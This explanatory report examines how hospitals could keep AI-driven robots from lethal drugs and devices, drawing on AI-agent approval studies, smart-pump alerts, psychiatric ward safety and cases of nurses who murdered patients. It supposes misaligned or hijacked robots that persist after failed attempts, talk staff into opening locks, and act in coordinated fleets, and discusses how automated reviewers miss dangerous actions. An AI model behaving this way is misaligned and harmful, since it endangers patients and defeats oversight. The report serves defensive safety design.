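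Many users skip permission checks altogether. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

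None of this research involved nurses or robots, and a nurse who knows the patient might catch a dose that looks wrong. The table applies the measured rates to the robot with one harmful request in 1,000, assuming hospital staff would behave like these users. The last row shows a hypothetical approver who is much better than any in the studies.

| Approver | Flagged harmful requests rejected | Chance of stopping the harmful request |
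|---|---|---|
| Rejects 3% of all requests at random | 3% | 3% |
| Performs like Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 5% |
| Rejects 7% of all requests at random | 7% | 7% |
| Performs like Anthropic's testers overall | 14% | 13% |
| Hypothetical careful approver | 90% | 86% |

Even the careful approver might not be enough, because a robot can ask again. If a robot made ten separate harmful requests, and the approver had an 86 percent chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through about 78 percent of the time. If the hospital suspended the robot after the first refusal, the chance of any getting through would be 14 percent. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a looser version of this rule, and returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

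Suspending a robot after every refusal would be impractical if many refusals were for minor reasons, such as a delivery at a bad time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A nurse could similarly have a "not now" button and a "this is dangerous" button, with only the second suspending the robot.

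### What reduces fatigue

The most direct remedy is to remove warnings that need no action. The children's hospital that Hughes and colleagues describe aimed to use the drug library for 75 percent of its infusions. The library update that raised use the most also reduced alerts the most. These effects may be connected, because a nurse who sees fewer pointless warnings has less reason to leave the library. If so, removing unnecessary soft limits also keeps more infusions under the hard ones. Souza and colleagues, however, found only a weak relationship between library use and the number of warnings, which averaged about 33 per 100 infusions.

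Small changes can remove many warnings. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a project that raised the soft limit for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, by a fifth. This cut the related overrides by about 55 percent. Over three months, alerts of all kinds fell from about 4 percent to 1.16 percent. But once a soft limit is raised, a mistaken dose between the old limit and the new one starts without any warning. Before raising a limit, a hospital should check how many real mistakes fell within that range.

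In Cincinnati, about a third of all warnings were for doses below a soft minimum. Melton and colleagues consider these warnings unlikely to prevent much harm when nurses set the dose. They matter more with robots, because a misaligned robot could harm a patient by giving too little of a drug. The pump could therefore stop showing most of these warnings to nurses but still record them. Melton and colleagues also point out that the pumps could not allow for an individual patient's needs. If a doctor could have approved a higher soft limit for the one patient with 827 warnings, nurses might have avoided most of that month's alerts.

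In Anthropic's automated reviewer, pruning warnings reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4 percent, but the combined system missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 92 of the first filter's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 6 of the combined system's. An approver would have far more reason to read the combined system's flags, but would never see about 17 percent of the dangerous requests. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

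In the experiment with paid testers, this kind of reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. An automated reviewer could help a hospital, but it is another AI model and can make mistakes. Anthropic doesn't let its reviewer read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. A hospital should take the same precaution. Anthropic also advises against replacing careful human review with the automated reviewer where the stakes are high.

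Another approach is to ask people to approve whole plans instead of each action. Claude Code users rejected only 3 percent of requests to take a single action, but 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, not danger, but people evidently read the plans. A nurse could approve a robot's whole medicine round once instead of approving 20 separate drawer openings. The drug cabinet would then have to block any item not on the approved list, since the robot might not follow the plan.

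The approval request also has to describe what will happen to the patient. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the request didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a technical command instead of its effect. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. A comparable drug request would show the requested dose beside the doctor's order and the patient's last dose.

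Some developers of prescribing software have tried systems that learn which warnings each person dismisses and stop showing those warnings. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A system that learned from tired staff could therefore hide warnings they had stopped reading.

A few actions are so dangerous that the hospital should block them outright rather than ask staff to approve them. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending confidential data outside the company. But people rarely choose such rules themselves. When Yan let 35 participants set their own rules for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules and "never" for 11 percent. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, while the "never" rules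 blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. A hospital that wants hard limits on a robot will probably have to set them in advance, because staff who can choose to be asked each time tend to do so.

### Why soft limits are still worth keeping

Over three years, nurses in Cincinnati overrode 8,075 warnings about doses above a soft maximum. If every soft maximum had been a hard limit, the pumps would have blocked all those doses, including painkillers for dying babies. Blocking a dose can also do harm. A soft limit leaves the decision to someone who can see the patient and knows why the dose is unusual.

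Soft limits also create a record of attempts to exceed them, including attempts that a much higher hard limit would not record. The pumps in Cincinnati logged the drug, rate, time and user's response for each warning. A pharmacist can use such a log to find a badly set limit, and could also use it to find a faulty robot. If a robot that normally never exceeds a soft limit did so for six patients in a week, that would be a good reason to take it out of service and investigate, even if none of the doses was dangerous.

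This works only if someone reads the log. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The log should also include doses that don't trigger a warning, because a robot could do harm over several days without ever exceeding a soft limit.

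## Do physical restrictions stop someone who means harm?

Physical restrictions stop some people who mean harm. They seem to work best against people with no authorised way past them, and badly against people whose jobs give them a key. The pump studies can't show either effect, because the nurses in them were trying to give the right dose. A misaligned or hijacked robot may deliberately try to give the wrong one and, if blocked, may look for another way to cause the same harm.

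Hospitals cannot ethically test whether physical restrictions stop people who are trying to kill. The nearest evidence comes from psychiatric wards that removed things patients could use to kill themselves, and from cases in which staff murdered patients. The ward evidence is relevant, even though suicidal patients are very different from attackers, because some patients search a room for dangers that its designers missed, as a harmful robot might.

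### Removing hazards from psychiatric wards

In November 2007 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ordered its hospitals to use a safety checklist on every mental health ward that treated actively suicidal patients. Every three months, staff recorded the hazards they found and what they had done about them. The checklist deals mainly with the building, and above all with anchor points, fixtures that could be dangerous to a suicidal patient. Mills and Watts report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that by the end of the first year, 113 facilities had found 7,642 hazards and dealt with 5,834 of them (76 percent).

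In *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016) searched the VA's investigation reports from 2000 to 2015 and found 29 suicides on mental health wards, 24 before the checklist was introduced and five after. The rate fell by 82 percent, from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions.

The checklist probably didn't cause all of that drop, because the rate was already falling. The table shows averages of the yearly rates that Watts and colleagues published.

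| Period | Suicides per 100,000 admissions |
|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | 5.4 |
| 2004–2007 | 3.3 |
| 2008 (first year of the checklist) | 3.6 |
| 2009–2015 | 0.3 |

The steep drop after 2008 fits the building work, since hospitals needed time to fix the problems they had found. But the rate had already been falling by roughly 12 percent a year from 2001 to 2007. At that pace, there would have been about ten deaths from 2008 to 2015, and there were five. By this rough projection, the checklist halved the deaths. Even that is uncertain, because when ten deaths are expected, there is about a 6 percent chance of five or fewer by luck.

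The study had no control group, but the team's first paper, from 2012, compared VA hospitals with others. It reported a fall of 62 percent in VA hospitals and an estimated 21 percent in other hospitals, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. The first paper also gave a much lower starting rate than the later one, 2.64 per 100,000 admissions, according to an abstract on the VA National Center for Patient Safety's website. The later paper doesn't explain the difference. The evaluators also weren't independent, since one of them, Peter Mills, told U.S. Medicine that he had worked on the checklist since its creation.

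Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Suicide in Psychiatric Inpatients*, an Austrian study, found that the suicide rate among inpatients had fallen by about two thirds in 20 years, much faster than in the general population, and suggests that prevention in hospitals may be the reason. *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm* reports that the rate among inpatients in Britain has not changed since 2016, although prevention efforts there have concentrated on the ward environment. One possible reason is that British hospitals had already removed the worst hazards by then.

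Watts and colleagues also can't rule out that some patients died after leaving hospital instead. Still, removing hazards probably saved lives on VA wards, and the effect lasted more than seven years, whereas the benefits of many mental health programmes fade once staff stop following them. Watching patients is less dependable. Watts and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of American inpatient suicides happened while staff were checking on the patient every 15 minutes.

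The VA's checklist was never complete. The review *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* describes researchers who asked patients about weak points on their ward. Most of the patients had already looked for some, and they pointed out many that the staff had not thought of. Mills still adds items to the checklist when a new kind of hazard turns up.

### Hospital staff who murdered patients

*A Strategy for Safety* (Gillese, 2019) reports on a public inquiry in Ontario into a nurse, Elizabeth Wettlaufer, who killed eight care-home residents. An expert witness, Beatrice Crofts Yorker, had collected the cases of 131 health workers in 25 countries who were prosecuted for serial murder or assault of patients between 1970 and 2018. Courts convicted 90 of them, for at least 450 murders in total, and she linked the same 90 people to more than 2,600 suspicious deaths.

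Of those 90, 54 used injectable drugs, and Crofts Yorker found no sign that any had brought their own. This suggests that the supply at work matters a great deal, but it doesn't show what the killers would have done without it. Wettlaufer could have bought the drug she used from a pharmacy without a prescription, but as Gillese points out, she didn't need to, because the homes kept it within her reach and didn't count it.

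*Care and Oversight Deficiencies Related to Multiple Homicides* (2021), a report by the US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, covers the case of Reta Mays, a nursing assistant in West Virginia who pleaded guilty to murdering seven patients in 2017 and 2018. The hospital's rules barred nursing assistants from entering the medication room without authorisation, but all the ward's staff could get in, and some of the drug carts stood unlocked and unattended. A working lock would have kept Mays away from the drugs in that room, though nobody can know whether she would have found them elsewhere.

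Mays's performance ratings rose from "fully successful" in 2015 to "outstanding" in 2017, and the hospital named her nursing assistant of the year that September, during the period of the murders. But she had faced allegations of excessive force in an earlier job at a jail, and a background check flagged possible problems that nobody at the hospital followed up. Her supervisors also spoke to her about two incidents at work, though the inspectors received no written record of this. A robot's good ratings could be just as misleading if nobody looked into the warning signs.

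Charles Cullen, a nurse, was authorised to handle the drugs he used to kill patients. He is serving a life sentence for murdering 29 patients in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *Detective’s efforts to identify victims of serial killer Charles Cullen shut down* (Kane, 2025) reports that there could be dozens or even hundreds more victims. Cullen told investigators that he had killed up to 40 people over 16 years, in nine hospitals and a nursing home (CBS News, *Two-State Probe Into Nurse's Past*).

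Locked storage didn't stop Cullen, because it had to open for nurses. Electronic records captured some of what he was doing. According to Crime Library's *Charles Cullen*, after two patients suddenly became critically ill, one hospital found that he had requested a drug on the nights before, but for other patients. Managers thought they had no evidence to confront him with, so they kept searching the records, and more patients were harmed. Crime Library adds that Cullen had learned to manipulate the computer records, and that nobody noticed the traces he left until he made a mistake. These details come from a popular account, so they are less certain than his convictions.

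Thieves have used the same gap. In a court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a nurse took an opioid from dispensing cabinets for named patients without the required doctor's order. The cabinets checked users' identities, and the nurse was authorised to use them.

Gillese nevertheless favours dispensing cabinets for care homes. They let a home keep smaller stocks, which makes a missing dose easier to notice, and they record drugs that many homes don't count. But Gillese quotes a witness who warned that a badly managed cabinet can become "a cupboard with a lock on it". Barcode scanning has a similar weakness. It records who gave which drug to whom only if the nurse scans the patient's wristband, and a nurse who intends harm can skip the scan.

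These cases don't show how often locks prevent murder. If a lock stops someone from killing, there is no victim and no trial, so the case never enters a collection like Crofts Yorker's. Killers who were never caught are missing too. The cases can only show how restrictions fail. Restrictions failed to stop Mays because the hospital didn't enforce them, and failed to stop Cullen because his job required access.

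### From people to robots

The argument for applying this evidence to robots has five steps:

1. If people who want to cause a death, their own or someone else's, can't reach the most dangerous things, fewer deaths follow.
2. One reason is that the wish often passes before the person finds another means.
3. Another reason is that the other means are harder to use or less deadly.
4. At least one of these reasons also applies to robots.
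5. So keeping lethal drugs and devices out of a robot's reach would reduce deaths.

The VA's results support the first step fairly well for suicide. The support is weaker for murder, because it consists of individual cases rather than rates. The second and third steps are the usual explanation for why restricting access prevents suicides, but Watts and colleagues didn't test them. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because an AI that pursues a harmful goal may differ from a person in the ways the argument depends on.

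### A goal that may not pass

A suicidal crisis often lasts hours or days, but a misaligned robot could keep its goal for as long as the hospital used the same model. It would not get tired or frightened, and it could wait for a night when few staff were on duty. It could also plan a series of steps that each looked like ordinary work but together caused harm.

Some robot failures are temporary. An attacker may lose access to the robot, or a malicious instruction hidden in one document may affect only the task for which the robot reads it. A locked drawer might then need to keep the robot out for only an hour. But a hospital can't count on this, because staff may not know whether a failure is temporary.

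A simple calculation shows why persistence matters so much. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of killing someone, and each failed attempt has a chance *q* of being the last. The chance that someone eventually dies is:

*s* ÷ [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

For a person, *q* includes the chance of giving up as well as getting caught. For a robot whose goal doesn't fade, *q* is only the chance that staff notice the attempt and take the robot out of service. The table shows the case where restrictions have cut *s* to 1 percent.

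| Chance that a failed attempt is the last | Chance of an eventual death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0% | 100%, given enough time |

If half of all failed attempts are the last, a better lock that cuts *s* from 1 percent to 0.5 percent also halves the risk of a death. If nobody ever notices a failed attempt, the better lock only delays the death. So a restriction that makes harm unlikely but not impossible can work well on people and poorly on a robot, unless someone is watching for failed attempts. The calculation is also generous in assuming that the robot learns nothing from its failures.

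Gillese recommends cameras and glass walls for medication rooms partly because they deter staff, and Wettlaufer told the inquiry that glass might have prevented the thefts. But the prospect of being seen may not deter a robot. Cameras would still help if someone were watching and could stop the robot in time.

### One flaw in many robots

Nurses who murder are extremely rare, and we can't infer one nurse's intentions from another's. But one person with access can do great harm. *Systematic analysis of homicidal poisonings in Germany* (Ohm and Seifert, 2025) covers 63 cases collected from press reports, with about 320 victims. A single nurse, Niels Högel, accounted for 85 of the victims.

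Robots that run the same AI model may all have the same flaw. Suppose 100 robots, roughly the number of Moxi robots that American hospitals rent, all have a harmful goal, and each has a 2 percent chance of eventually causing a death, as in the second row of the table. If each hospital dealt only with its own robot, the chance of at least one death would be about 86 percent.

The risk would be far lower if hospitals shared what they noticed. If the robots made their attempts one after another, and every hospital stopped its robots after the first attempt that anyone noticed, the chance of a death would be 2 percent for the whole fleet. According to The Hospitalist, cover-ups and staff privacy policies kept Cullen's earlier employers silent, so each new hospital had no warning about him. A robot has no career or right to privacy to protect, but reporting it could damage its manufacturer's reputation.

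Sharing warnings would not help if all the robots acted at the same moment. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of killing someone, 100 simultaneous attempts would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one death. An attacker who controlled a fleet through a central server could order such an attack. Robots misaligned in the same way might also act together without communicating, if the same event, such as a date or a software update, triggered them all.

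### Whether the substitutes are less deadly

*Substitution* means turning to another way of causing harm, or another place to cause it, when the first is blocked. *Brave Clarice* (Menshawey and Menshawey, 2022) describes how a Texas hospital responded to suspicions about Genene Jones, a nurse on its children's intensive care unit. The hospital limited the unit to nurses with a higher qualification, which excluded Jones without accusing her of murder. She moved to a friend's clinic, where a child died in her care, and a court later convicted her of murder.

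Physical restrictions protect only the patients in the building that has them. If a hospital returns a suspicious robot to the manufacturer without saying why, that robot, or another one running the same AI model, might go to a care home with fewer locks.

Within one building, the effect of a restriction depends largely on what else the robot can reach. If a hospital locks up one lethal drug but leaves an equally lethal one in an open drawer, a robot that can plan could still do almost as much harm. A person in a crisis may have settled on one method and not look for another, but there is no reason to expect this of an AI. Hospitals therefore need to restrict equally dangerous drugs and devices together, because restricting them one at a time, after each incident, would leave alternatives for a robot that looks for them.

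If a hospital did manage to keep all its highly lethal drugs and devices away from a robot that meant harm, the robot's remaining means would mostly be less effective. It could still run into someone, hold back a delivery or enter a false record. A collision usually harms one person and is hard to miss. A late delivery often leaves a nurse time to fetch the drug, if the nurse knows it is late. These harms can still kill, and neglect is the hardest to recognise, but none is as quick and quiet as a large dose of the wrong drug. The third step of the argument therefore applies to robots reasonably well, even though the second may not.

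Hospitals should worry most about robots getting around restrictions by asking people for help. A robot that couldn't open a drug drawer might give a nurse a plausible reason to open it. The software experiments showed that people approve most of what AI agents ask for, so a lock gives little protection if staff will open it whenever the robot asks.

### Access that a robot never needs

A hospital can restrict a robot far more tightly than it can restrict a nurse or a patient, which is a good reply to the worry about persistence. Nurses need access to dangerous drugs, so any lock that opens for them will also open for a nurse who intends murder. Psychiatric patients live on the ward, so they need beds, doors and bathrooms, which the hospital can make safer but can't remove. Nurses and patients also have hands that can use almost anything in the room.

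A robot that delivers linen doesn't need a key, a badge for the medication room or an account on the dispensing cabinet, so the hospital never has to provide them. The hospital can also choose a robot with no arm, or one whose gripper can hold a laundry bag but can't work a syringe. A software update may make an arm more skilful, but it can't add an arm to a cart or change the shape of a gripper.

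These choices can bring *s* in the calculation to zero for a particular route, and then persistence makes no difference. A robot that has no cabinet account can't use one, whether it tries once or a million times, and neither can a thousand copies of it. This protection is much stronger than what the VA had on its wards, where staff could reduce the hazards but never remove all of them.

A physical restriction works only if the robot cannot use the restricted route. Mays was forbidden to enter the medication room but could still open the door. A hospital makes the same mistake if it tells a robot to stay out of a room but leaves the robot's badge working.

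The reply also doesn't cover robots that need lethal drugs for their work. The compounding robot in Beijing has to handle the drugs it mixes, so no lock can keep them from it, which puts it in a position much closer to Cullen's. A hospital has to limit how much such a robot can take and check what it produces. Other robots could end up in the same position as hospitals give them more to do. If a hospital lets its linen robot into the medication room to save a nurse the walk, it loses its one advantage over the hospitals that employed Cullen, which was that it could keep the robot away from the drugs.

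## How can a facility keep lethal drugs and devices from a robot?

A facility can remove a lethal item, reduce the amount within reach, lock it up or use parts that don't fit together. It can also require a person's action or a sign from the patient, or divide the work so that no robot can both bring a drug and start its infusion. Hospitals already use versions of all six methods on people. The strongest evidence concerns vincristine, a cancer drug. Injecting it into the spine from a syringe has killed more than 140 patients, but there are no reported cases of that mistake when the drug is supplied in a small bag. Taking concentrated potassium off wards has probably saved lives too. The evidence for the other methods is thinner, and none of it comes from robots.

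### Remove the item

Concentrated potassium chloride is the classic example of removal. Diluted, it treats dangerously low potassium, but undiluted it can stop the heart. Staff sometimes injected it by accident because its ampoules looked like those of salt water and sterile water, which they use to flush lines and dissolve other drugs. *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998) estimated that these accidents killed five to ten people a year in the United States.

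After a death of this kind, one hospital acted early and withdrew its vials of the concentrate. In *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse* (1990), Brauer and Rendell-Baker write that they could think of no situation on a ward or in an operating room where someone would need the concentrate immediately, and their pharmacy could mix infusions at any hour. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High risk medication alert* (2003) quotes the Harvard doctor Lucian Leape calling this solution "excruciatingly simple".

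In 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England and Wales to restrict potassium chloride concentrate to intensive care and similar areas. For *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (2005), Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts just after the deadline. Of the 125 areas without permission to stock the concentrate, 120 had none, and only one of the other five was a general ward. The hospitals had about six weeks' notice of the inspections, which may have improved the result. The study did not measure deaths, and it ended too early to show whether the ampoules later returned to those areas.

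Evidence on deaths is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting*, an official of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says serious potassium events fell substantially after the commission's 1998 warning. But hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and The Joint Commission (2023) warns against drawing conclusions about trends from its data. According to Health Care Logistics' *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!*, a death that ISMP described in 2021 was the first from accidental direct injection of the concentrate that ISMP had reported in 14 years. At the 1998 rate, 70 to 140 Americans would have died that way in that time. Some deaths probably went unreported, but it is hard to believe that so many did.

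Removing potassium ampoules did not prevent every potassium error. Kuitunen and colleagues describe an Australian programme that cut the number of ampoules dispensed from 10,100 to zero, while potassium incidents fell from 23 to 9. The programme also changed how staff prescribed and gave potassium, so removal may not explain the whole fall. ISMP Canada's *Change Management in Response to Preventable Tragedies* (2019) describes two incidents in which children died, although deaths from such errors had been declining in Canada. Someone flushed one child's line with concentrated potassium phosphate, and the other child received ten times the required amount of potassium chloride because of a preparation error.

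The 2021 death is the most relevant to robots. The hospital kept the concentrate only in its pharmacy, as the rules required. During a resuscitation in intensive care, a pharmacist asked for a vial, someone brought it to the patient's room, and after a series of misunderstandings someone injected it undiluted. A delivery robot could make this kind of failure more likely because it makes fetching a drug easier. Taking the concentrate off the ward's shelves doesn't keep it out of the ward if a robot will bring it on request, so the hospital also has to ban it from the robot's cargo.

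### Reduce the amount or strength within reach

Patients need many dangerous drugs, so a ward can't remove them all. It can keep less of them. If no other safeguard works, the most that a robot could give from the stock within its reach is:

largest possible dose = number of containers × volume of each × concentration

The hypothetical drug in the discussion of pumps contained 2 units per millilitre, and the usual dose was 5 units an hour. A 100-millilitre bag holds 200 units, enough for 40 hours. A 10-millilitre syringe holds only a tenth as much, 20 units, which lasts four hours. But syringes require six deliveries a day instead of fewer than one, and each delivery could be late or bring the wrong drug.

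Dilution leaves the total amount of a drug the same, but a given volume carries less of it, so an overdose takes longer to enter the patient and staff have more time to notice. Ready-diluted potassium bags work this way, and they also spare nurses from mixing the concentrate.

The change brought some new risks in the English and Welsh hospitals. Some wards began using stronger ready-mixed bags that their doctors had never used before. One chief pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues that the hospital had to show it wasn't just moving the risk from the ampoules to the bags. Another pharmacist described a consultant who gave the stronger solution as a single quick injection. One hospital waited three months for some of its bags, and its assistant chief pharmacist feared that staff would go back to the ampoules if supplies were unreliable.

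Drug strength is still a common source of error. Of the 440 potassium incidents and near misses examined in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, 149 (34 percent) involved the wrong concentration. None of the 149 caused serious harm, which suggests that most of the mistakes were fairly small or that staff caught them in time.

Single-patient doses that the pharmacy prepares in advance can be safer and faster to give than doses mixed on the ward. In one study that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, staff in a simulated emergency started an infusion in 156 seconds with ready-filled syringes and 276 seconds when they prepared the drug at the bedside. Errors were 17 times less likely with the ready-filled syringes. In another study, 5 percent of infusions made by a pharmacy machine missed the intended concentration by more than 10 percent, compared with 22 percent of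 infusions mixed on wards. A compounding robot that works as intended could therefore make patients safer.

But the nurse then has to trust whoever filled the syringe or bag. ISMP's *Warning! Overwrap labeled potassium chloride 10 mEq/100 mL* describes factory-made bags that could be four times as concentrated as their outer wrapping indicated. The manufacturer recalled the bags, and FDA's *Potassium Chloride Injection, 10 mEq and 20 mEq by ICU Medical* mentions no reports of harm. ISMP advises staff to scan the barcode on the bag itself, and a hospital should require the same of a robot.

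A much worse failure happened at a Nashville hospital in August 2026. Four patients awaiting joint replacements received spinal injections of potassium phosphate instead of the anaesthetic mepivacaine, according to Ascension (2026), which runs the hospital. A week later, one was on life support and the others had not regained feeling in their lower bodies.

WPLN, the city's public radio station, reported the state investigators' findings. A pharmacy technician picked up the wrong vials, which had similar labels. The barcode scan seemed not to work, so the technician typed in the information by hand, which the computer allowed without a pharmacist's approval. Two more technicians handled the vials without noticing the mistake, and one of them filled the syringes and photographed each step. A pharmacist looked at the photographs and records for 29 seconds, approved them and attached labels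 for the anaesthetic. The pharmacist also missed that there were only five syringes, although the order was for six.

Typing in the details let staff skip the check, as basic mode does on a pump. After the pharmacist attached the labels, nobody in the operating room could have identified the drug by looking at the clear fluid. A compounding robot fills syringes and bags at this same stage, so ready-filled doses reduce the harm a robot on the ward could do but increase the harm one in the pharmacy could do.

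Ascension now stores high-alert drugs separately, stops work after any scan alert for a spinal drug until someone has independently resolved it, and has a second pharmacist check the result. Federal regulators accepted its corrective measures on 16 September. It is too early to know how many errors the measures will prevent.

### Lock it away

A dispensing cabinet keeps drugs on the ward but opens only for people it can identify. Nova Scotia Health's *Automated medication dispensers boost safety in Nova Scotia* describes the installation of 469 cabinets across the Canadian province. Anaesthetists open theirs with a fingerprint. The province's cabinets dispensed more than six million doses in the last three months of 2025, or roughly 140 per cabinet per day if the 469 handled them all. Nova Scotia Health says the cabinets reduce the risk of errors but gives no figures for errors or deaths.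 Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed 46 studies, none of which examined automated drug distribution, so the case for cabinets rests mostly on how they work.

A drug cabinet that opens one small compartment, or dispenses a single item, exposes only the requested drug. If the cabinet unlocks a whole drawer, a robot with permission to take one drug could reach everything in it.

Locked storage also gives no protection while it is open. Lankshear and colleagues found that all 87 areas with potassium concentrate kept it in locked storage, but many of the cupboards were so full that nurses had to take out several boxes to find the right one. A robot with an arm should not be within reach of the open cupboard while a nurse does this. The same applies to a delivery robot's open drawers, and Dartmouth's rule that only designated staff may open them in designated places is a good model.

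### Make parts that don't fit

For decades, hospitals used one kind of fitting, the Luer connector, for many purposes. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* lists its use on lines into veins, feeding tubes, spinal lines and breathing equipment. Staff could therefore connect a syringe or tube to the wrong place. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia* cites a review of 130 misconnections involving spinal lines and nerve blocks between 1999 and 2019. In 71 of them, a drug meant for a vein went into the epidural space or the fluid around the spinal cord. In 36, an epidural drug went into a vein. A woman died after childbirth because of this second kind of mistake, according to *Addressing human factors in the recognition and management of local anaesthetic systemic toxicity*.

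The newer spinal connector, NRFit, is narrower and longer than a Luer connector, so the two don't join properly. The international standard for NRFit dates from 2016. *Nasogastric/nasoenteric tube-related adverse events* explains that feeding tubes have a separate connector that should not fit an intravenous line.

*Critical incidents in acute pain management*, a German analysis of incident reports, concludes that separate connectors would have prevented many of the incidents. This is a judgement about past cases, and comparing injuries before and after hospitals changed their connectors would be more convincing. Doctors documented problems with Luer connectors in 1968, but according to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, hospitals were still far from a consistent changeover 50 years later. A ward that uses robots should replace all its old connectors, because any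 left in a cupboard will still fit each other.

*Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* points out that a special connector doesn't stop someone from drawing the wrong drug into the correct spinal syringe. The Nashville patients received the wrong drug by the intended route, so a connector designed to stop wrong-route injections would not have helped them. Theirs was not the first accident of this kind. IVTeam's *Potassium chloride administration errors* summarises a review of 28 patients who received potassium chloride in or near the spine. Twenty-two of them became paraplegic, and three died.

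Changing the container has worked better for vincristine, a cancer drug that is given into a vein and is almost always fatal if it goes into the fluid around the spinal cord. *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (Noble and Donaldson, 2010) says that doctors had known of this mistake since the 1960s and that vigorous efforts had not eliminated it. The mistake can happen because some patients need vincristine in a vein and a different drug in the spine, and both used to come in syringes.

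Many hospitals first diluted vincristine in larger syringes, hoping the size would discourage doctors from injecting it into the spine. The size could warn a doctor of a mistake, but it didn't prevent the injection, and patients still died after receiving the drug from 10- and 20-millilitre syringes, according to *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine*. Hospitals then began supplying the drug in small bags, which drip through tubing into a vein and are hard to mistake for a spinal injection.

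ISMP counts more than 140 known deaths from vincristine syringes and no reported wrong-route cases with small bags. Hospitals used syringes for much longer, so the two totals are not a fair comparison of risk. But 94 percent of hospitals in a 2021 survey described by The Joint Commission (2023) said they always put vincristine in small bags. If bags had not helped, wrong-route cases with them would probably have appeared by now. The FDA finished removing syringe instructions from American vincristine labels in April 2022.

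The main objection to bags was that a slow drip might let the drug leak into the surrounding tissue and badly damage it. CancerNetwork's *Mini IV drip bag delivery vincristine avoids risk deadly errors* reports no leaks in more than 1,300 doses at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 430 (at 95 percent confidence), so leaks may happen, but they can't be common.

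Small bags prevent mix-ups very well, but they may be less effective against a robot that is trying to cause harm. The bag still contains a lethal drug, so the hospital also has to control who can handle it and what equipment they have.

### Require a person or a sign from the patient

An interlock can block a dangerous action until a person allows it. Industrial robots, for example, often have a switch that the operator must hold halfway down while working close to the robot. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder in alarm. A hospital could use one for a robot that helps to lift a patient. Because a nurse has to stay and watch, the switch takes too much staff time for routine errands, but it is reasonable for a short, dangerous task. The switch has to be somewhere the robot can't press it.

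Similarly, a facility could require two people to release a drug, such as by keeping a cabinet shut until two nurses have identified themselves. This is stronger than asking for a second signature, because a drawer can be opened without one. Lankshear and colleagues found 13 cases in which the required second signature for potassium was missing. Staff in one intensive care unit refused to sign the register because they had already signed the patient's care plan and were short of time. Kuitunen and colleagues cite research suggesting that two-person checks need the second person to be present throughout, without distractions or time pressure. These conditions are hard to meet on a busy ward, so a hospital should save two-person release for a few drugs. Two people can also make the same mistake, especially if the second relies on the first.

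Another kind of interlock depends on the patient's condition. With patient-controlled analgesia, patients press a button to give themselves a small dose of painkiller, usually an opioid, and the pump then blocks further doses for a set time. The button is a safeguard because a patient who is too drowsy to press it gets no more. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* recommends this treatment only for patients who understand the button and can press it without help. A robot that pressed it for a sleeping patient would bypass this safeguard, even if the purpose was to relieve pain. Robots should not be able to reach the button, and staff should never ask them to press it for a patient.

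Slowed breathing is the most serious danger of these pumps. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* gives its incidence as 2.3 percent and explains that occasional checks can miss it because the nurse's visit wakes the patient, who then breathes faster for a while. A pump can monitor the patient continuously instead. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* tested a pump that pauses if the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold. When the pump restarts, it makes the patient wait longer between doses. It would take a much larger study to show that such pumps prevent deaths.

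Designers must choose which sign should stop the pump. *Postoperative respiratory state assessment using the Integrated Pulmonary Index* recorded 337 breathing events in patients recovering from anaesthesia, of which 59 (18 percent) involved low oxygen. A pump that stopped for every event would often interrupt pain relief for patients who had enough oxygen. Waiting for low oxygen would interrupt pain relief for fewer patients but could stop the pump too late for some.

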